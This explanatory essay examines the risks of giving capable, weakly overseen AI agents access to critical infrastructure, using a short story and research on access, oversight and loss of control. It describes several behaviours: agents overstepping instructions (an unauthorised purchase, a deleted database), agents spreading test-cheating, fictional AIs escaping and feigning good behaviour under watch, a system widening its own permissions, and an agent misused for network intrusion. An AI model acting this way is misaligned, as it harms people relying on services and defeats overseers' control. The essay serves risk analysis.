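# The danger of connecting a highly capable but poorly supervised AI system to critical networks and infrastructure

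## A child-like machine online: the story and the basic terms

Software runs much of the equipment that people depend on, from power stations and water pumps to railway signals and card payments. AI safety, the field that studies how artificial intelligence could cause harm and how to prevent it, is concerned in part with what happens when a very capable AI system gains wide access to that equipment while the people responsible for the system can barely follow what it does. Even if nobody intends harm, a system that has an odd or badly worded goal, or that makes a mistake, can do as much damage as its access allows. A chatbot that can only talk may mislead the person reading, but the same software could flood a street if it controlled a city's pumps. How likely serious harm is, and how far it could spread, depends a good deal on which networks the system is connected to, what kind of access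 it has, and who can shut it down.

The very short story *Toy Box Earth* presents this concern as a joke. It appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. The science writer Brian Clegg wrote it for the July 2015 issue, according to the University of Utah's *Table of contents for issues of Communications of the ACM*. ChatGPT was released more than seven years later.

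### The plot of "Toy Box Earth"

A President has funded the most powerful artificial intelligence in existence, but so far it has produced only problems and requests for more funding. She visits the laboratory of Professor Skinner and her assistant, Doctor Rhine, to ask what the money has achieved. The machine is called Th1nk, after an old IBM slogan. Skinner says it is far more intelligent than people, and its makers assumed it would do what they told it to. They found out too late, she says, that it was interested only in itself. By then it had worked its way into defence, power grids and air traffic control, and now they would not dare stop it.

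Th1nk watches television all day. Rhine calls it a "wirehead", a science-fiction word for someone who feeds pleasure straight into the brain and wants nothing else. It has watched every film and programme and moved on to books, which it reads in order of publication. It stopped at 1865 because it had fallen in love with *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Th1nk can control any computerised factory, which in the story means every factory, and suddenly all new clothes had playing-card patterns. Rose-breeding stations started turning white roses red. Flamingos and hedgehogs, the mallets and balls of the book's croquet game, turned up at the games makers, and Rhine never found out how they got there.

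As the President listens, Th1nk has reached *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871) and reads out the passage in which Alice wonders whether looking-glass milk is good to drink. Because of that one line, Rhine advises the President to shut down the dairy industry. Skinner explains that many molecules, including sugars, come in left-handed and right-handed forms, which human digestion handles differently, so mirror-image milk would cause indigestion at best. "Th1nk is a child, and we live in its toy box," Skinner says. The characters infer the danger from Th1nk's habit of reading an extract before it gets out the matching toys, though it has not threatened the milk.

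The President then demands aloud that somebody stop Th1nk, and Skinner points out that it can hear her. Th1nk skips ahead to 1979 and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the comic novel in which aliens demolish the Earth to make way for a bypass. In a harsh, deep voice, it announces that the planet "is scheduled for demolition" in slightly less than two minutes. When the President asks how it could do that, Rhine reminds her who pushed through the doomsday satellites. Skinner tries to persuade Th1nk that this is all a story playing in its processors, but the text breaks off with 42 seconds to go (42 is the novel's answer to everything), and the reader never learns whether he succeeds.

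The story is not evidence, and comparing a machine to a child has limits. For example, a parent can carry a child out of the room. But Clegg got some of the details right. Th1nk got into the power grid on its own, while it could reach the satellites because people had built them and left them accessible. We need a few terms to distinguish these two failures.

### AI agents, and what they can do in late 2026

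Th1nk is an extreme case of an AI agent, an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools rather than only answering questions. If a parcel never arrives, an ordinary chatbot can draft a complaint for you, while an agent with access to your mailbox and the shop's website can also send it, read the reply and claim the refund.

Six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain give a fuller description in their joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). According to the guidance, the core of such a system is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to produce more of it. The model is connected to tools, outside sources of data, a memory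 and planning components. A designer sets the agent's goal (one of the guidance's examples is "minimise downtime for this server"), the conditions under which it should act, and its privileges. The agent then works without a person at every step, and some agents start further agents to handle parts of the job. The agencies contrast this with generative AI, which makes text or pictures for a person to use. That person normally decides what to do with the output, whereas an agent can act without anyone making that decision, which is the main source of both its appeal and the difficulty it poses.

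"Highly capable" also has a concrete meaning by now. As of December 2026, the strongest agents, working alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But agents are still not dependable, and the agencies warn that language models quite often make mistakes and fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible inventions. In the same guidance, they note that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence. Th1nk is supposed to be cleverer than everybody around it, but a real system could be dangerous without being that clever if it had access to critical controls.

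### Access, deployment context and oversight

Researchers do not agree on which abilities would make an AI system uncontrollable, or on how much of each it would take. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore look at the system's surroundings, which people can inspect and change today. Several of the terms here come from their report.

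An affordance is a resource or opportunity for action in a system's surroundings, such as an internet connection, an email account or the controls of a machine. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance, for instance to read, change or delete. Access means having both. Stix and colleagues illustrate the difference with a social media site. An agent may reach and read the site but lack permission to post. Or it may have permission to post but no way of reaching the site, so it can't use that permission until someone connects it.

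The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an everyday example of getting this wrong. A calendar bot arranges meetings for whoever asks, but it can read everybody's calendar instead of only that person's. The bot needs the affordance, a connection to the calendars, to do its job, but somebody set the permission too wide, probably because that was easier. The trouble in the story is worse, because nobody authorised Th1nk to dye shirts. Permissions restrain a system only to the extent that they are enforced, and whatever rules existed about using Th1nk's network connection to the factories did not stop it.

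An AI system's deployment context is the task it performs and the setting in which it performs it. Stix and colleagues compare a system that scans old documents for an army with one that helps the same army pick targets. Both settings are military, but they call only the targeting system high-stakes. At home, the same model might sort one family's holiday photographs and pay another family's bills, where a malfunction could mean a missed mortgage payment. On their account, a context is high-stakes if people can reasonably expect a malfunction to do severe damage, and if the setting is complex and leaves little time to respond, so that trouble spreads before anyone reacts. They add that a malfunction is not necessarily more likely in such a context. They would refuse deployment in a few contexts whatever the benefits, including direct control of nuclear weapons and, presumably, of doomsday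 satellites.

Oversight is people's ability to see what a system does, understand it, and step in before it does harm. A driving instructor can see the road, has enough experience to tell a wobble from a swerve, and has a second brake pedal. The agencies recommend similar human control points at several stages of an AI agent's work. A person watches the task live and can interrupt it, certain decisions require a person's approval, and afterwards someone audits what happened and can reverse it.

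By that standard, the laboratory in "Toy Box Earth" has poor oversight, though its roomful of monitors could suggest otherwise. Rhine can follow Th1nk's progress in detail, and his screens even show which year of English literature it has reached. But he only partly understands what he sees, as with the flamingos, and he has no way to step in.

Broader permissions also make a system harder to oversee. Stix and colleagues give the example of a system with permission to run any code on a machine. It can act without its user's knowledge, which in practice removes the human from the process, even if the organisation chart still shows one.

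### Critical infrastructure and operational technology

Critical infrastructure means the systems that deliver services a society cannot do without, such as electricity, water, transport, communications and payments. Under the USA Patriot Act of 2001, which Stix and colleagues quote, systems and assets are critical if losing them would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety.

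Definitions of critical infrastructure vary. The European Union's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, lists energy, transport, banking, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, public administration and space among its sectors of high criticality. American officials add dams, nuclear reactors and the defence industry. Food is not on the European high-criticality list, so Clegg's dairies would fall outside it, but the power grid that keeps their milk cold would be covered. Garment factories are not generally considered critical. An AI system with access to all of these at once would probably not treat the critical ones differently from the rest.

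Power and water companies use two kinds of computer. Office computing handles information such as email, customer accounts and invoices. Operational technology is the computers and devices that control physical equipment such as valves, breakers and pumps. Most homes have a small version of both, in a laptop and a boiler controller. A laptop failure takes up an afternoon and perhaps loses a document, but if the boiler controller fails in January, the pipes may freeze, and restoring data from a backup won't thaw them.

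Because of that difference, readers learn rather little from a report that a utility "uses AI". An agent that answers billing questions and one that can open a valve may run on identical software, but a billing error usually leaves time for correction, while an error at the valve may not. Th1nk made no such distinction, and it both read novels and ran factories.

### Loss of control

Loss of control of an AI system means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. It is like a skid, in which a driver can still turn the wheel and press the brake, but the car no longer responds.

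Definitions of loss of control differ on whether people can regain it. Stix and colleagues compare two definitions that came out of large international consultations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which leaves open the possibility of recovery. The *International AI Safety Report* has a stricter definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

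Stix and colleagues respond by grading events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to interrupt. The lowest grade, deviation, causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. For example, OpenAI's agent Operator once bought something after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before any purchase. Another AI system deleted a whole database despite an instruction to leave the code alone. Stix and colleagues do not count such cases as loss of control, because people could easily stop the system and the damage stayed small. Bounded loss of control causes great damage that people can contain, though perhaps only with great effort or expense. Strict loss of control is permanent and total, with human extinction as the main example. Of the 12 concrete scenarios they found in the literature and plotted on these two scales,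 eight were bounded and four strict.

The playing-card shirts do not fit this scheme. They do almost no harm, so they look like deviation, yet nobody in the story can contain them. This seems to be a weakness in the grading more than in the story, because people can lose control of a system well before it does anything terrible, and the first signs may be merely silly. Stix and colleagues come close to saying this when they call loss of control a creeping problem whose starting point may be very hard to identify, as it was for Skinner, who could not have named the day she lost control of Th1nk.

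### Attackers and hostile machines

Using AI as a weapon is a different problem from supervising it poorly, because the attacker supplies the bad intent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an organisation that lets an agent install security patches on its devices and gives it broad permission to write to their files. When a malicious insider asks the agent to apply the patch and also clean up the firewall logs, which record traffic in and out of the network, it does both.

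In another of their examples, an agent whose goal is to keep a system running as much as possible switches off security updates because they require restarts. Somebody stated the goal badly, and the agent had enough access to meet it literally, with no insider or trickery involved. This is the kind of danger discussed here. Attackers are still a secondary concern, because overly broad access also helps them, and narrowing it reduces both risks.

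Loss of control does not require a machine that hates people, an idea that belongs mostly to films. Stix and colleagues name two things that could cause it. One is misalignment, a difference between what a system pursues and what its makers or users want. The other is malfunction. They argue that malfunctions might still occasionally happen even if researchers solved misalignment completely, since it is hard to guarantee in advance that they will not. In Clegg's story, everything Th1nk does before the ending, from the shirts to the suspect milk, comes from a great fondness for Lewis Carroll rather than hostility. The ending is less clear, because Rhine takes the countdown as Th1nk's reply to a threat.

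## The argument and the comparison with a child

The worry behind "Toy Box Earth" is easier to test as a list of premises. Each premise concerns one AI system in one deployment context and could be false.

1. The system can do a great deal. It carries out long, skilled tasks and does not merely describe them.
2. It has wide access to equipment or networks that people depend on.
3. It sometimes acts in ways that nobody wanted.
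4. The people who oversee it miss some of those acts, or notice them too late.
5. The systems it reaches pass faults on to other systems.
6. Stopping it is slow, or costs so much that people hesitate.

If all six hold and the system runs long enough, it will probably do serious harm that nobody intended. None of the six requires the system to be hostile. The first four alone lead only to a bad act that nobody catches in time, which could be as small as a wrong water bill. The harm grows because faults spread and people are slow to disconnect the system.

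"Sometimes" and "some" are vague, though. The third premise holds whether a system goes wrong once a century or every day. A sceptic can also argue that the first premise makes the third less likely, since a more capable system should make fewer mistakes. Answering both objections requires figures on how often capable systems go wrong.

A global catastrophe does not follow from these six premises. A week-long power cut in one region would be serious harm, but most of the world would not be directly affected. The stronger conclusion also requires that the damage reach many countries or essential services at about the same time, that backups and manual operation fail too, and that nobody interrupt the process. For the catastrophe to be permanent, there must also be a reason the survivors could not rebuild. Evidence of a local failure does little to support any of these further claims.

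### Capability, autonomy and access

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, approach the problem from the other end. They start with the worst outcomes and ask what would have to go wrong on the way there. They call this a failure-mode analysis, after the engineers' practice of listing the ways in which something can fail, though they do the conceptual part only and estimate no probabilities. They reject the idea that a more capable AI is simply a more dangerous one. For a system that acts on its own, they offer this instead:

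capability + autonomy + access → potential for consequential external action

Autonomy is the extent to which a system chooses and carries out its own steps without a person approving each one. The plus signs represent a combination of properties rather than a sum of scores. The arrow leads only to the potential for harm, so actual harm needs further explanation.

Sienicki and Sienicki also object to multiplication as a general rule. It would rate a brilliant system with no access as harmless, because anything times zero is zero. But a system that can only produce text still affects the world if an engineer reads its advice and turns the valve. Someone with bad intentions can also do a lot of damage using a system with hardly any autonomy, because the person supplies the missing initiative.

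They then add persistence (how long the system's activity continues), strategic competence (how well it copes with people who resist it) and the weakness of the safeguards around it. Because they assign no values to these factors, the formula is almost impossible to refute and predicts nothing by itself, but an assessor can use it to decide what to examine. It also covers only part of the six premises. Later in the analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki address how faults spread and how people stop them. There they set out six transitions between hazardous AI activity and a permanent loss for humanity, and ask for a separate argument for each.

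### Counting the acts that nobody catches

The third and fourth premises become less vague with a little arithmetic:

unnoticed harmful acts = actions × rate of improper acts × share missed

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day in a water company's network. One action in 10,000 is improper, meaning that the company would have forbidden it, and the people and software checking the agent miss 10% of improper actions. With these invented figures, the agent acts properly 99.99% of the time, which would probably be considered very good for an employee, but it still does something improper every five days on average. An improper action goes unnoticed every 50 days, or about 7 times a year.

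Now suppose the agent's error rate falls tenfold, to 1 in 100,000, and the company gives it a hundred times as much to do, so it takes 200,000 actions a day. If the checks still miss 10% of errors, the number of uncaught errors rises tenfold, to about 73 a year. To bring that back to about 7, the checkers would have to miss only 1% while covering a hundred times as many actions.

So the sceptic is right that a more capable system may err less often, but the number of errors also depends on how much work people then give it. With the same improvement and only five times the work, the total would instead halve. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar race between what AI systems can do and what people can control, and they concede that nobody has a common scale on which to subtract one from the other. A company could at least measure actions, error rates and missed errors.

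The formula is crude in other ways. It counts every improper act as harmful, although many would do no damage, and it treats seven misfiled invoices the same as seven wrongly opened valves. The share of improper acts missed is also unlikely to stay at 10% as the work grows. Human reviewers will have less time for each action, and the errors that get past them are presumably the ones that look like normal work. On the other hand, automatic checks can keep up with the agent's pace, and a company can block the agent from taking certain actions.

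### When every copy makes the same mistake

A water company could probably cope with seven unnoticed errors spread evenly over a year. But the multiplication gives only an average, which stays the same if all seven happen on one morning. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that expected losses add up whether or not the losses are independent, but that dependence between them can greatly change the chance of several severe losses at once.

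In another invented case, 1,000 pumping stations each run their own copy of one AI model. On any given day, each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of shutting its station down by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, one station fails every ten days or so, and three fail on the same day roughly once in 18 years. A repair crew can handle that. If all the copies instead react the same way to the same trigger, such as an unfamiliar date format, the stations run without a fault for about 27 years on average, and then all 1,000 stop together. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but an inspector who compared the first five years of records would very likely judge the second arrangement safer.

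Copies of a model share any defects from its training, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that, in the extreme case where many institutions use the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated and having many decision-makers no longer adds any diversity.

Real copies are not quite that uniform, partly because there is some randomness in how a language model produces its answers. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how close they come. They set up a simulated prediction market, in which traders buy shares in the answer they believe, and filled it with ten copies of a small open model. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. If N copies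 have an error correlation of ρ, they are worth this many independent forecasters:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

For ten copies at 0.70, that comes to about 1.4. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the value cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.43 here. When Begin and colleagues went from 5 copies to 40, accuracy stayed flat, and the ten-copy market did no better than one copy alone. They traced much of the correlation to a common stage of training in which developers push a model towards the answers people prefer. In one family of models, that stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

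Small models taking a quiz differ greatly from frontier agents running pumps, and the quiz's focus on popular misconceptions may have inflated the correlation. Still, the result suggests that a company using a second copy of an agent to check the first may miss errors that both copies make. Using a different model as the checker helps somewhat. Across four model families, Begin and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.40, at which ten forecasters are worth a little over two independent ones. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so using a different model may help less as models improve.

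Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave teams of agents programming problems that each included a faulty test. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. Agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record held only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

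In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always marked "rejected". Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejecting cheats. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Models also differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A broken test makes cheating very tempting, so these percentages should not be applied to a power station. But they show that an error rate measured on one agent working alone can be badly wrong for the same agent in a team.

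### How far a machine resembles a child

Skinner's comparison of Th1nk to a child is right in two ways. First, a child can have power without judgement. A four-year-old who releases the handbrake of a parked lorry is dangerous because of the lorry, and being bright for its age does not make the child safer. Second, a child can do harm without malice, for example by putting a goldfish in warm water to make it comfortable. Parents deal with both problems mainly by controlling what the child can reach, which in this report's terms means limiting its access.

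The idea of a machine as a child is much older than Clegg's story. The British mathematician Alan Turing wanted a computer that could pass for a person in a written conversation. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he estimated that programming an adult mind by hand might take about sixty people fifty years, if none of their work had to be thrown away. He therefore proposed programming a child's mind, which he hoped would be like a new notebook, and then educating it.

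The teacher would educate the machine partly through rewards and punishments. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal would make it more likely to. Turing noted that this doesn't assume the machine has feelings. He also saw that rewards and punishments convey very little information, so the teacher would need another way to communicate, such as a language for giving orders. He had experimented with one such machine and taught it a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

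Turing anticipated two of the premises, though he was not writing about danger here and neither seems to have troubled him. He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. This ignorance is a problem for oversight. He also observed that learned processes never produce a completely certain result, since otherwise the machine could not unlearn them. One should therefore expect occasional unwanted acts from a machine that learns.

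Turing also knew that the comparison had limits. His machine would have no legs, so nobody could ask it to fill the coal scuttle, and it could not go to school because the other children would make too much fun of it. This lack of company matters, because a good deal of what adults call judgement probably comes from the years a child spends among bigger people who look after it and complain when it hurts them. A language model may know far more about people than any child does, but it has learned mostly from text and has never had to live with them.

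A child is also weak and slow, and cannot be copied. A toddler can empty perhaps one cupboard before an adult steps in, while the improved agent in the water company example takes more than two actions every second, day and night. If a thousand copies of the agent are running, correcting one in the middle of its task leaves the other 999 unchanged. Once someone finds a fault, however, the developer can often repair every copy with one update.

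The comparison is perhaps most misleading because children grow up. People put up with a child's mistakes partly because they expect fewer next year, but a deployed system does not make fewer mistakes merely by running longer. Its developers have to change it, and the new version may have new faults.

### SantaNet, Clippy and the uses of fiction

In *The ghost of Christmas yet to come*, published in The Conversation, Thompson, Salmon and colleagues (2020) imagined a similar comic scenario in which "SantaNet", an AI far cleverer than people, replaces Father Christmas. SantaNet has the kindly goal of delivering presents to all the world's deserving children in one night. It might put every child under secret surveillance to find out who deserves a present. It could then lighten its workload by raising the standard for good behaviour or encouraging children to misbehave. It might also use up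 the Earth's resources making toys, and if it kept the tradition of giving coal to naughty children, it would need enormous coal mines.

The naughty list is the best part of the scenario because it shows in one step how a system could meet a goal as worded and defeat its purpose. No data is needed to show that this is possible. The rest of the scenario depends on assumptions that Thompson and colleagues make, including that SantaNet has an army of drones and would win any confrontation. They offer no evidence that anyone would give such a system drones. They present the scenario as a way to draw attention to the risks of more realistic systems, and it works well enough for that.

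The other scenario, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* by the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2022), is much more detailed. Gwern set out to tell a takeover story using only known kinds of neural network, and hoped it might "stretch your imagination". A researcher starts a routine training run and goes out to the bars. At three in the morning, with nobody watching, the system's ability leaps, which appears on the graphs as a small bump. The system then reads an old web page about an evil AI called Clippy and considers whether it might be Clippy. It begins to act a little more like Clippy, takes this behaviour as further evidence, and convinces itself that it is Clippy.

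The AI escapes through a badly written website, steals cryptocurrency to buy computing power, and spreads to about a billion devices. A government laboratory's AI finally tells its managers to push the big red button, but they don't have the authority, so they order a second analysis. Humanity is finished within about a month.

Gwern also compares the machine to a child, but for a different reason. Th1nk behaves like a child who doesn't know any better, whereas Clippy knows that its makers would disapprove. Gwern likens Clippy to a small child or a dog that will pretend to care about anything as long as there are treats. More teaching might help a system like Th1nk, but one like Clippy may only learn to behave when somebody is looking.

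*It looks like you're trying to take over the narrative*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, goes through the plot step by step and rejects nearly all of it. The critic mainly objects that Gwern gives Clippy no rivals. If a general-purpose model could find such valuable software flaws, thousands of specialised models would have found them long before, and somebody would have exploited or repaired them. Banks and cloud companies also check large customers, sometimes in person. The critic worries that readers use the story to reinforce a fear they already have.

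Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that some companies find software flaws and sell them to governments instead of reporting them, which leaves the flaws open, and that being able to break into a system doesn't mean being able to repair it. Another thought that an AI could hire people to attend its meetings. The critic's point about rivals held up better. A commenter who defended much of the story granted that a lone engineer with no competitors was somewhat implausible, though a very large company or state project might have few competitors of its own size. This exchange is more useful as evidence than the story, because it turns the plot into claims people can check, such as how quickly defenders repair flaws and how carefully cloud companies vet their customers.

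Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely, though it also makes it feel more real, and readers easily overlook this. If a scenario has ten steps, and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the whole scenario comes true about a third of the time. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that many other scenarios lead to the same ending, so ruling out one of them proves little. But then the argument depends on how likely the ending is by any route, and a single scenario, however well told, cannot establish that.

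The opening of Gwern's story depends much less on such guesses. The researcher's company gives its systems live internet access during training because training on stored copies of websites would produce worse agents. The run is too small to require a month's notice and an ethics board's approval, and nobody stays up to watch it. These are ordinary decisions about cost and convenience, and one can check whether real organisations make similar ones.

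## How AI systems come to have access

Real organisations usually connect their AI systems in smaller steps than the company in Gwern's story. A utility tries a chatbot that answers questions, finds it useful, and then connects it to one more system.

### Five levels of access at a water utility

Suppose a town's water utility uses a language model at its treatment works, and the model misplaces a decimal point and calculates a chlorine dose ten times too high. The amount of harm depends on what the utility has let the model access.

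At the lowest level of access, the AI system only advises. An engineer at a water treatment plant, for example, asks it in a chat window how much of a chemical to add to a tank. The dose changes only if she accepts the answer and enters it herself, and she has probably dosed that tank often enough to notice if the figure is wrong.

The utility might then let the system read live data from its flow meters and chlorine sensors. The system still can't change anything, but its answers cite the plant's own readings, which makes a wrong dose look more credible. The wrong dose may also appear in a report at the start of every shift instead of in a single conversation. A system with access to the plant's layout and readings can also disclose them to the wrong person.

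At the next level, the system proposes changes for approval. It fills in the dose, and the operator presses a button to accept it. Previously, someone had to enter a mistaken dose by hand for it to take effect. Now one can get through if an operator who has approved forty sensible changes that day doesn't read the next one closely.

If the system makes changes on its own, it can raise the dose overnight while everyone is asleep, then change dozens of other settings before anyone looks at the first. The equipment still sets limits. A dosing pump sized for a small town may be unable to deliver ten times the usual amount, and a separate alarm may go off. The utility can also estimate the worst that could happen by listing the settings the system is free to change.

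A list of the system's permissions is no longer reliable once the system can widen them itself. For example, a utility might ask it to manage staff accounts, a job that includes the power to grant permissions. If the chlorine alarm keeps interrupting its work, the system could give itself permission to change the alarm's threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a comparable case, in which a system with access to cloud computing may be able to create new computing resources, which it would need in order to copy itself and run elsewhere. An agent that a network administrator runs under his own account may have this level of access from the first day, however small its task.

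The levels describe how much harm is possible but give little indication of how likely it is. They also don't account for breadth, so a system that only advises a national grid's control room could contribute to far more harm than one that runs a garden sprinkler by itself.

### Access through the people who take advice

A chatbot that persuades an engineer at a water treatment works to change a chemical dose has, in effect, used her access to the controls. The utility's records will show that she changed the setting but probably not where she got the figure, which makes any mistake harder to trace.

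*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, gives a possible example on a much larger scale, the tariffs that the United States announced in April 2025. The rates followed a formula that made little sense to the group, but four popular AI models recommended it when people asked them how to set tariffs. The government denied having used AI and would not say who had done the calculation. An official in a hurry could have come up with a crude formula unaided, so the resemblance doesn't prove that officials used AI. If they did, a chatbot that could only display text affected the trade of much of the world.

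### Access given, taken and left open

An AI system can be given access by someone with the authority to grant it, or it can take access without permission, for example by exploiting a software flaw. In "Toy Box Earth", Th1nk took access to the power grid, whereas politicians gave it access to satellites by passing a space-defence bill.

Today's AI agents already have some of the skills needed to take access they haven't been given. Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, describes a 2025 case in HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to target about 30 organisations, including banks, government agencies and chemical manufacturers. The attackers presented the operation as legitimate security testing. The agent then mapped networks,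 identified valuable systems and moved between machines with little human involvement. Because people chose the targets and disguised the purpose, the case doesn't show whether an agent would do this unprompted.

A good deal of access is neither deliberately given to an AI system nor taken by it, because nobody decided on it. When a supplier adds an AI feature to software that a utility already uses, for example, the feature can read whatever the old software could read. The utility can find the access it has given by checking its own settings. Access that nobody decided on may also be listed there unnoticed, but access that a system has taken won't be.

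### The plan to keep advanced AI offline

Many people who worried about advanced AI once expected its makers to keep it isolated from the world. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea of an "oracle", an AI that would only answer questions. Bostrom, a philosopher, discussed "boxing" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which means confining a system physically and restricting what information gets out. He doubted that this would be enough, because even a strictly confined system could influence whoever read its answers, and a sufficiently clever one might persuade that person to let it out.

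Six months before Clegg's story appeared, Tim Urban published a story on his blog, Wait But Why (2015), in which such a rule is broken. Robotica, a start-up with 15 employees, builds a machine called Turry that writes "We love our customers" on cards in convincing handwriting. Its goal is to write and test as many notes as it can, as fast as it can, and to keep improving. When the engineers ask Turry what would help, it asks for more samples of casual English, with slang and loose grammar.

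In the fictional story of Turry, a self-learning AI, the engineers at Robotica can supply its material fastest by connecting it to the internet. Robotica and every other AI company in the story forbid connecting self-learning AI to the internet. But rivals are close behind, and loading the material by hand would take far longer. The engineers also tell themselves that Turry is well below human intelligence and that they can always disconnect it again, so they connect it for one hour. A month later everyone on Earth is dead, and Turry goes on to cover the planet with stacks of notes.

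For an hour online to lead to human extinction, the machine must be far more capable than the engineers thought, and Urban simply assumes that it is. The engineers' excuses for connecting it are much more believable, and most will be familiar to anyone who has worked to a deadline.

Companies probably would not all follow a rule to keep their AI systems offline. ChatGPT could not search the web when OpenAI released it in November 2022, but by March 2023 the company had begun connecting it to outside services and a browser. Developers can study a system offline, but an agent that claims refunds or books repairs needs a connection to do its job. Most people also use these models over the internet, with the model running on the developer's computers, so some connection exists before anyone has considered what the system should be allowed to do.

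Utilities have faced a similar situation before. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji et al., 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how network connections made it convenient for operators to monitor and run equipment remotely but also gave attackers a new way in.

### Why organisations widen access

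The most obvious pressure to give AI systems access is financial. Ewbank mentions AlphaEvolve, a Google agent that recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, which is a large amount of hardware. Savings like that recur every month, while the accident that wider access might cause may never happen. A manager who refuses access gives up visible savings, and if the refusal prevents an accident, nobody will see that it did.

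Competition weakens safety in some industries and rewards it in others. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are sceptical of the more dramatic forecasts about AI, argue that requiring a person to approve every action removes most of the benefit of automation. The person then either approves actions without properly checking them or loses out to a less safe competitor. They also list industries in which companies once competed by cutting safety, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, and say that regulation ended this by making companies bear the costs. In the self-driving car industry, by contrast, the more careful Waymo led the market, while Uber's lax unit and the aggressive company Cruise both failed.

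Water utilities seldom have local rivals, so competition probably reaches them mainly through their suppliers, who compete on features. In interviews for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), some executives said they had seen this happen at Australian utilities and communications companies. One said vendors were "effectively turning [features] on", and security teams found out afterwards. Employees also used approved software, with data they had permission to see, in ways that nobody had assessed. This presumably went unchecked because the software and the data were each allowed.

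Permissions also tend to stay in place after they are no longer needed. For example, an engineer might let an agent change pump settings for a weekend trial, then not revoke the permission because keeping it causes no immediate problem and removing it might disrupt another program. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), an Apollo Research report by Stix and colleagues, recommends reassessing such arrangements at set intervals and whenever the risk changes.

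### Staff who use AI without approval

Security specialists use the term "shadow AI" for AI tools that employees use without their organisation's approval. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at the Australian research agency CSIRO studied it in critical infrastructure by interviewing 32 managers and executives at 27 Australian operators between December 2025 and April 2026. Ten of the operators were in water and sewerage, ten in energy and seven in communications.

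All but one of the operators reported unapproved use of AI tools. The exception said it had blocked them early. Elsewhere, one interviewee guessed that "close to 80 or 90% of people" used them, and another admitted using one to prepare a technical report. Employees mostly used them to draft documents, summarise regulations and get help with code. Interviewees rarely saw bad intentions behind this. Approved tools came late or did less, some internal databases dated from the 1980s, and budgets ran on four- or five-year cycles. One interviewee said everybody already had Gemini, Google's chatbot, on their phone.

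The damage so far has mainly been leaks of information. Staff uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory submissions to public chatbots, and at one organisation leak-detection software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. The interviewees described no serious harm to services. Many doubted that bans would help, because an employee who can't open a chatbot at work can photograph the screen.

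The most important finding for the argument about access is that interviewees knew of no unapproved AI agents. The only unapproved use they knew of was people chatting with AI and then deciding for themselves what to do. The interviews suggest that shadow AI at the 26 operators is used almost entirely for advice.

This finding is only partly reassuring because it depends on what senior managers know. Some of the same managers said that administrators "can install anything" and sometimes did so without asking. One organisation learned that employees had built their own document-search systems around AI models only when the employees wanted to share them. An unapproved agent would probably be discovered in the same way, after it had been running for a while. The interviews are good evidence that unapproved agents are uncommon in these organisations, but weaker evidence that there are none.

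### How far AI has entered infrastructure

Approved AI is hard to count. For the Georgetown workshop in June 2024, Crichton and colleagues reviewed American government reports and some of the research literature. By then, the Department of Homeland Security had sorted more than 150 uses of AI in critical infrastructure into ten categories, but it had not said what the individual uses were. In office security, AI programs had scanned logs for anomalies since the 1990s. Utilities also used AI for tasks such as forecasting power demand.

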